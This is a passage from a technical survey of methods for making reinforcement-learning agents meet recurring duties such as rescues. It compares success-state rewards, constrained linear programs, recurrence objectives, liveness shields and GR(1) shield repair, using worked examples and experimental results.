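The probability of reaching the success state is the probability of satisfying the requirement, $\Pr(N = \infty)$, plus false credit for runs that pass some marked steps and then get stuck. This false credit tends to 0 as $\xi$ does. A finite MDP has only finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, so once $\xi$ is small enough, the false credit can't change which of them is best. Hahn and colleagues prove that below some threshold for $\xi$, a policy that maximises the probability of reaching the success state also maximises the probability of satisfying the requirement.

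When $\xi$ is above the threshold, the learner can choose the wrong policy. Suppose the robot must guard one of two river banks. On the north bank, someone falls in at once, the robot rescues them with probability 0.9, and nobody else ever falls in. On the south bank, nobody falls in for 500 steps, and then someone falls in where the robot can't reach them. With $\xi = 0.01$, the south bank leads to the success state with probability $1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 0.993$, so the learner prefers it, although the robot is certain to fail there. With $\xi = 0.001$, that probability drops to 0.39 and the learner chooses correctly. But as in the construction of Zeitler and colleagues, the right $\xi$ depends on transition probabilities that the learner may not know, and a very small $\xi$ makes the reward rare. The learnability theorem of Yang and colleagues implies that no method can avoid this problem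 in every environment.

The construction mirrors the random deadline and needs only the same single flag as memory. Under a random deadline, even a robot that answers an endless series of requests ends up in $\bot$. Here that robot succeeds with probability 1, but so does a robot that makes each person wait 10,000 steps. The robot also has no reason to deliver packages, because only the success state earns reward. Zeitler and colleagues put a similar jump inside their penalty construction to keep a separate reward.

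### When a probability equals a long-run average

If the robot has only one person to rescue, the designer can make the rescue an absorbing state, one that the system never leaves, and give a reward of 1 for every step spent there. A run that reaches this state at step 100 has an average reward of 0.9 over its first 1,000 steps and 0.999 over its first 100,000. The average tends to 1 however late the rescue happens, and stays at 0 if it never does.

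Omidi, Begum and colleagues (2026), in *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach—Avoid Problems*, prove this equality for every policy. Let $\tau$ be the step at which the run enters an absorbing target set $\mathcal{R}$. The run is in $\mathcal{R}$ at step $k$ exactly when $\tau \le k$, so

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \Pr(s_k \in \mathcal{R}) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \Pr(\tau \le k) \;\longrightarrow\; \Pr(\tau < \infty).$$

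The limit follows because $\Pr(\tau \le k)$ converges, and the averages of a convergent sequence have the same limit. If the robot could leave the target, the average would instead measure the fraction of time it spends there. A robot that rescues someone every 1,000 steps forever would average only 0.001.

Omidi and colleagues maximise the probability of reaching $\mathcal{R}$ while requiring a probability of at least $\delta$ of never entering a set $\mathcal{O}$ of harmful states, which is also absorbing. Both probabilities are long-run averages, so a linear program can solve the problem if the transition probabilities are known. Its variables are $z(s,a) \ge 0$, the share of time that the system spends in state $s$ taking action $a$ in the long run, and $y(s,a) \ge 0$, the flow through $s$ and $a$ beforehand. The program maximises the total of $z$ over $\mathcal{R}$, keeps its total outside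 $\mathcal{O}$ at $\delta$ or more, and requires for every state $s$

$$\sum_a z(s,a) = \sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\, z(s',a'),$$

$$\sum_a z(s,a) + \sum_a y(s,a) = \mu(s) + \sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\, y(s',a').$$

The equation for $z$ alone makes the long-run behaviour self-sustaining. The equation with $y$ connects it to the distribution $\mu$ of the first state.

A stationary (memoryless) policy may be unable to achieve the linear program's solution. Suppose the robot has to throw a heavy hook to the person. Each throw misses with probability 0.9, saves the person with probability 0.099 and injures them with probability 0.001. If the robot keeps throwing, it eventually injures the person with probability 0.01. Suppose the limit on the probability of injury is 0.0099. Any stationary policy that throws with positive probability at each step eventually reaches the full 0.01, so the only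 stationary policy within the limit never throws and has a rescue probability of 0. The linear program gives a rescue probability of 0.98. Omidi and colleagues use an example of this form to prove that the gap between the linear program's value and that of the best stationary policy can be arbitrarily close to 1.

Their policy closes the gap with one bit of memory. It follows one stationary policy, computed from $y$, until a random moment, then switches permanently to another, computed from $z$. In state $s$, it switches with probability $z_s/(z_s+y_s)$, where $z_s$ and $y_s$ are the totals over all actions. In the hook example, the robot gives up permanently with probability about 0.001 before each throw. It gives up on 1% of people in total, some of them before the first throw. A robot with a counter could make up to 43 throws for each person and then stop. This also respects the limit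 and rescues 97.9% of people, and it seems a fairer way to use the same allowance.

In one experiment, a ship had to cross a windy river to a port without hitting an island or leaving the river. It could also anchor in shallow water and stay there safely forever. The table shows the outcomes under the optimal policy.

| Required probability of safety | Reaches the port | Anchors forever | Enters a harmful state |
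|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 8.3% | 86.7% | 5.0% |
| 0.85 | 40.1% | 44.9% | 15.0% |
| 0.65 | 66.9% | 0% | 33.1% |

A strict safety limit makes the ship give up its journey in most runs, so a designer needs to look at both probabilities before choosing $\delta$. Omidi and colleagues also found that, at nine of twelve safety levels, the optimal policy did better than a stationary one built from the same solution. Its largest relative advantage was 16%, when it reached the port with probability 0.160, compared with 0.138 for the stationary policy. These results are for a grid model whose transition probabilities came from 100 simulated samples per state and action, and Omidi and colleagues say the guarantees don't automatically extend to the continuous system.

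### Duties that recur

A rescue service has no final state that completes its task. Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives*, therefore consider two sets of states, $F$ and $F'$, that the system should visit infinitely often. They maximise the probability of visiting $F$ infinitely often, while requiring a probability of at least $q$ of visiting $F'$ infinitely often. For the delivery robot, $F$ could contain the states in which it completes a delivery, and $F'$ the states in which the waiting flag is off.

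Their method turns this problem into one about absorbing states:

1. Find the maximal end components.
2. Merge each of them into a single state, where the robot can either leave by one of the exits or choose to stay forever.
3. Let the choice to stay lead to one of four absorbing states, depending on whether the component contains states from $F$, from $F'$, from both or from neither.
4. Solve the resulting reachability problem as a constrained average-reward problem.
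5. Translate the solution back. In a component where the robot has chosen to stay, it picks at random among the actions that can't take it out.

Random movement inside a component visits all its states infinitely often with probability 1, so the robot keeps both delivering and rescuing. But it may be slow. In a corridor of 1,000 cells, a robot that steps left or right at random takes about a million steps on average to get from one end to the other. Wagner and colleagues also describe a version without random movement, which adds one bit to record which of the two sets the robot visited last. The robot can then alternate between the depot and the river by direct routes. Without either the bit or randomness, a robot at a fork would take the same branch every time and neglect one of its two tasks.

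An optimal policy may also pick one of two such policies at the start of a run and follow it throughout. The objective depends only on whether deliveries continue forever, so one delivery a year scores the same as one every minute.

For learning, Wagner and colleagues assume a simulator that can sample the next state for any chosen state and action. The number of samples per state and action is then, up to logarithmic factors,

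$$\frac{1}{p} + \frac{B}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error in both probabilities, $B$ bounds the average time until a run settles into its final set of states, and $p$ is a lower bound on the probability of any possible transition inside a maximal end component. They prove that no algorithm can do much better.

For a single rescue, $B/\varepsilon^2$ is enough. If the lever opens the lock gate with only a tiny probability per pull, the run takes a long time to settle into its final loop, and a large $B$ accounts for the difficulty. But if the gate closes after each rescue and traps the next person, the robot is in its final loop from the beginning, so $B$ is small and only $p$ reflects how rare the crucial transition is.

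Finding the end components takes a realistic number of samples if $p$ isn't too small. For 100 states, 4 actions and $p = 0.01$, about 1,500 samples per state-action pair bring the chance of missing an internal transition below 1%. For $p = 0.000001$, the same bound requires 15 million. If $B$ and $p$ are unknown, the learner can run the algorithm repeatedly with growing estimates of $B$ and shrinking $\varepsilon$. Its errors then tend to 0 with probability 1, but as with the other guarantees in the limit, there is no way to determine how close they are to 0 at a given time.

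### Why blocking actions does not force progress

A program can fail to fulfil an obligation in two ways, and blocking actions helps with only one of them. *Keeping Behavioral Programs Alive* (Yaacov, Elyasaf and Weiss, 2024) gives an example that shows both. In behavioural programming, the developer writes a separate module for each requirement. At every step, each module may request, wait for or block events, and the program selects a requested event that no module has blocked.

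Their program schedules trains at a level crossing. One module requests three freight trains, another requests three maintenance trains, and a third requests passenger trains at any time. A further module blocks each new freight train until a maintenance train has passed since the last one. If all three maintenance trains go first, a freight train can follow, but the program then blocks the second freight train forever. A shield could prevent this by holding back a maintenance train. But the program can also alternate two freight and two maintenance trains and then select passenger trains forever, so that the third freight train never runs even though it remains possible at every step.

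Blocking passenger trains at some point would solve the problem, but the requirement doesn't specify when. Any finite number of passenger trains may go before the freight train, and a shield that allows every finite delay also allows an endless one. By contrast, for a safety property, a shield that permits every action from which safe behaviour remains possible allows exactly the acceptable runs.

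Yaacov and colleagues let developers mark a module's state as "must-finish", which works like a waiting flag. A run is live if every module leaves its must-finish states again and again. Giving each module its own flag matters when duties overlap. If another person always falls in before the robot has rescued the previous one, a single "someone is waiting" flag stays on forever even though the robot rescues everyone.

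They describe two ways to execute such programs. One translates the program into a Büchi automaton with a separate set of marked states for each module, so that a synthesis algorithm can find live runs. The other translates it into an MDP with rewards for live behaviour, so that reinforcement learning can handle programs with too many states to enumerate. However, an approximate neural network does not give the exact guarantee that synthesis does.

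### Shields that raise the probability of progress

A shield can force progress without a fixed schedule if it changes how likely an action is. *Follow the STARs* does this with a strategy template, which consists of three kinds of rule:

- The robot must never take an unsafe action.
- It may take a "co-live" action only finitely often.
- If it visits the states of a "live group" infinitely often, it must take one of the group's actions infinitely often.

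In the corridor with a person waiting at cell 5, each move to the right from cells 2, 3 and 4 can form its own live group. A robot that shuttles between cells 2 and 3 visits cell 3 infinitely often, so it must eventually step right from there. The same then applies in cell 4, and the robot reaches the person. A single group for all three moves would not be enough, because shuttling already includes the step from cell 2 to cell 3.

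At run time, the shield counts how often the robot has visited a group's states since it last took one of the group's actions. Let $\mu(a)$ be the probability with which the trained policy chooses action $a$, let $n$ be the count, and let $\gamma_S$ be a parameter for the strength of enforcement. For a live action, the shield replaces $\mu(a)$ by

$$\mu(a) + \gamma_S\, n$$

and then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Unsafe actions get probability 0, and co-live actions lose probability each time the robot takes them. Finally, the shield removes any action whose probability is at or below a threshold $\theta$ and rescales again.

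Suppose the policy in cell 3 moves left with probability 0.99 and right with probability 0.01, and let $\gamma_S = 0.1$ and $\theta = 0.05$. After one miss the probability of moving right is 0.10, after five it is 0.34, and after ten it is 0.505. On average, the robot first moves right on about its fifth visit. After 188 misses the probability of moving left has fallen to 0.05, so the shield removes that action and the robot has to move right.

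The threshold therefore gives the shield a hidden deadline, measured in visits. "Never more than 188 misses in a row at cell 3" is a safety property, and together with similar limits for the other cells it implies the duty. The resulting limit on the whole wait can be very loose. In the corridor it is millions of steps, because a cell's count restarts after every step forward. But the designer doesn't have to work out how long a rescue takes, as they would to set an ordinary deadline.

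The shield requires knowledge of which transitions are possible, but not of their probabilities or the rewards. If the template is correct and the run starts where the requirement is achievable, the shielded policy satisfies the requirement on every run or with probability 1, depending on the type of template. *Follow the STARs* states that computing a template has the same worst-case complexity as computing a single winning strategy.

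The paper also proves that for small enough $\gamma_S$ and $\theta$, the shielded policy loses at most $\varepsilon$ of the original discounted reward, provided that the requirement is achievable from every state. The result extends to average reward if the system also allows the robot to alternate forever between earning reward and fulfilling the requirement. A small $\gamma_S$ keeps the loss small by making the robot postpone the required event, as a small tolerance does in the construction of Zeitler and colleagues. The engineer should therefore not tune $\gamma_S$ for reward, and the same applies to the length of a deadline.

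In one of the three experimental settings, a robot trained for reward on 383 random grids also had to keep visiting a certain region. Raising $\gamma_S$ made the visits more frequent but lowered the reward, and the reward fell more steeply when the region was far from the rewards. Simply adding random moves to the policy also leads to infinitely many visits with probability 1, but the visits remained rare however much randomness was added. In a cooking game with up to 2.2 million states, computing the shield took about an hour.

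The third setting was a simulated lunar lander that had learned to land safely anywhere but now had to land on a randomly placed pad. Over 200 trials, it landed on the pad 10.5% of the time without a shield, 31% with a safety shield that only blocked leaving the area or landing elsewhere, and 87% with the liveness shield. Successful landings took an average of 8,082 steps with the safety shield and 4,650 with the liveness shield. These results support the argument that blocking bad actions isn't enough. However, the liveness shield's guarantee applies only to a simplified model in which each engine command moves the lander one cell on a 60 × 60 grid, not to the real dynamics, and 13% of trials still failed.

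### Keeping the event possible when the environment changes

Georgescu and colleagues use a fragment of temporal logic called GR(1) for their shields. A GR(1) specification lists assumptions about the environment and guarantees that the system must provide as long as those assumptions hold. Both lists can contain events that must happen infinitely often as well as rules for single steps. A synthesis algorithm computes the states from which the system can still provide its guarantees. This takes polynomial time, whereas synthesis for full linear temporal logic takes doubly exponential time.

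One of their examples is a mine whose pump must run when the water is high but must stay off when methane is present. To require that high water always recede eventually, they again use a waiting flag, which turns on with high water and must be off infinitely often. This can't be guaranteed if methane could stay in the mine forever, so they assume that the mine is infinitely often free of methane for two consecutive steps. No monitor can observe a violation of that assumption, so the system can only warn an engineer when there haven't been two such steps in a row for a long time.

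The shield blocks any action that would break a step rule or make a required event impossible. Georgescu and colleagues state that it does not enforce the event itself. A designer could make the shield enforce rescues by handing control to the synthesised strategy after a certain wait, but that wait would again be a deadline.

The method adds a repair step. When the environment breaks an assumption, a logic-based learner weakens the assumption until it fits the observed behaviour. If the system can no longer meet its guarantees, the learner weakens those too, as little as possible, and the algorithm computes a new shield. In the mine, the original assumption was that methane and high water never occur together. Once they do, the repaired rule requires pumping only when there is no methane.

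In tests where the two occurred together, the repaired shield satisfied both rules in every evaluation episode across ten training runs. The fixed shields failed in every episode. A fixed controller built from the repaired rules also complied, but its reward was −1,018, compared with −765 for the learner with the repaired shield.

In the Atari game Seaquest, the specification required the submarine never to run out of oxygen and eventually to reach the depth of every diver. When oxygen began to drain twice as fast as assumed, the repaired shield kept the submarine from running out in every evaluation episode, and the fixed shield did so in none. The score averaged 59 with repair and 76 with a shield designed for the faster rate, but the standard errors were 20 and 14, so the difference may be due to chance. The success rates count only the oxygen rule, so a submarine that kept its oxygen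 but never reached a diver's depth would count as a success.

The repair also dropped the duty to reach divers at depths that had become too dangerous. This is reasonable in a game, and the method makes the change explicit. But for a rescue robot, a stronger current could lead the learner to drop the duty to rescue people at a remote bend of the river. Someone should review such a change and arrange another way to rescue them.

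### Comparison with a deadline

The table compares these methods with a deadline of $k$ steps.

| Method | Accuracy for the duty | Knowledge needed | Added memory | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Also forbids late rescues | When $c$ and $e$ hold | Counter up to $k+1$ | No wait exceeds $k$ steps on runs that avoid $\bot$ |
| Success state (Hahn, Perez and colleagues) | Exact if $\xi$ is small enough | How small $\xi$ must be | Waiting flag | An optimal policy has the best chance of fulfilling the duty |
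| Omidi and colleagues | Exact for a single rescue | All transition probabilities | One bit | Best chance of a rescue within the safety limit |
| Wagner and colleagues | Within $\varepsilon$ | A simulator and bounds on $B$ and $p$ | One bit, or random moves | Nearly optimal, with high probability |
| *Follow the STARs* | Also limits missed chances to progress | Possible transitions | A count per live group | The event occurs on every run or with probability 1 |
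| Georgescu and colleagues | Keeps a rescue possible | Rules for the environment | The specification's variables | Step rules hold, but a rescue may never come |

Of these methods, only a deadline lets the designer directly choose how long a person may wait. A strategy template could come close, because the shield allows $\gamma_S$ to change during a run. If $\gamma_S$ rises the longer someone has been in the water, the robot can finish a delivery early in the wait but becomes increasingly likely to head for the river as the wait goes on. A late rescue still counts as a success.
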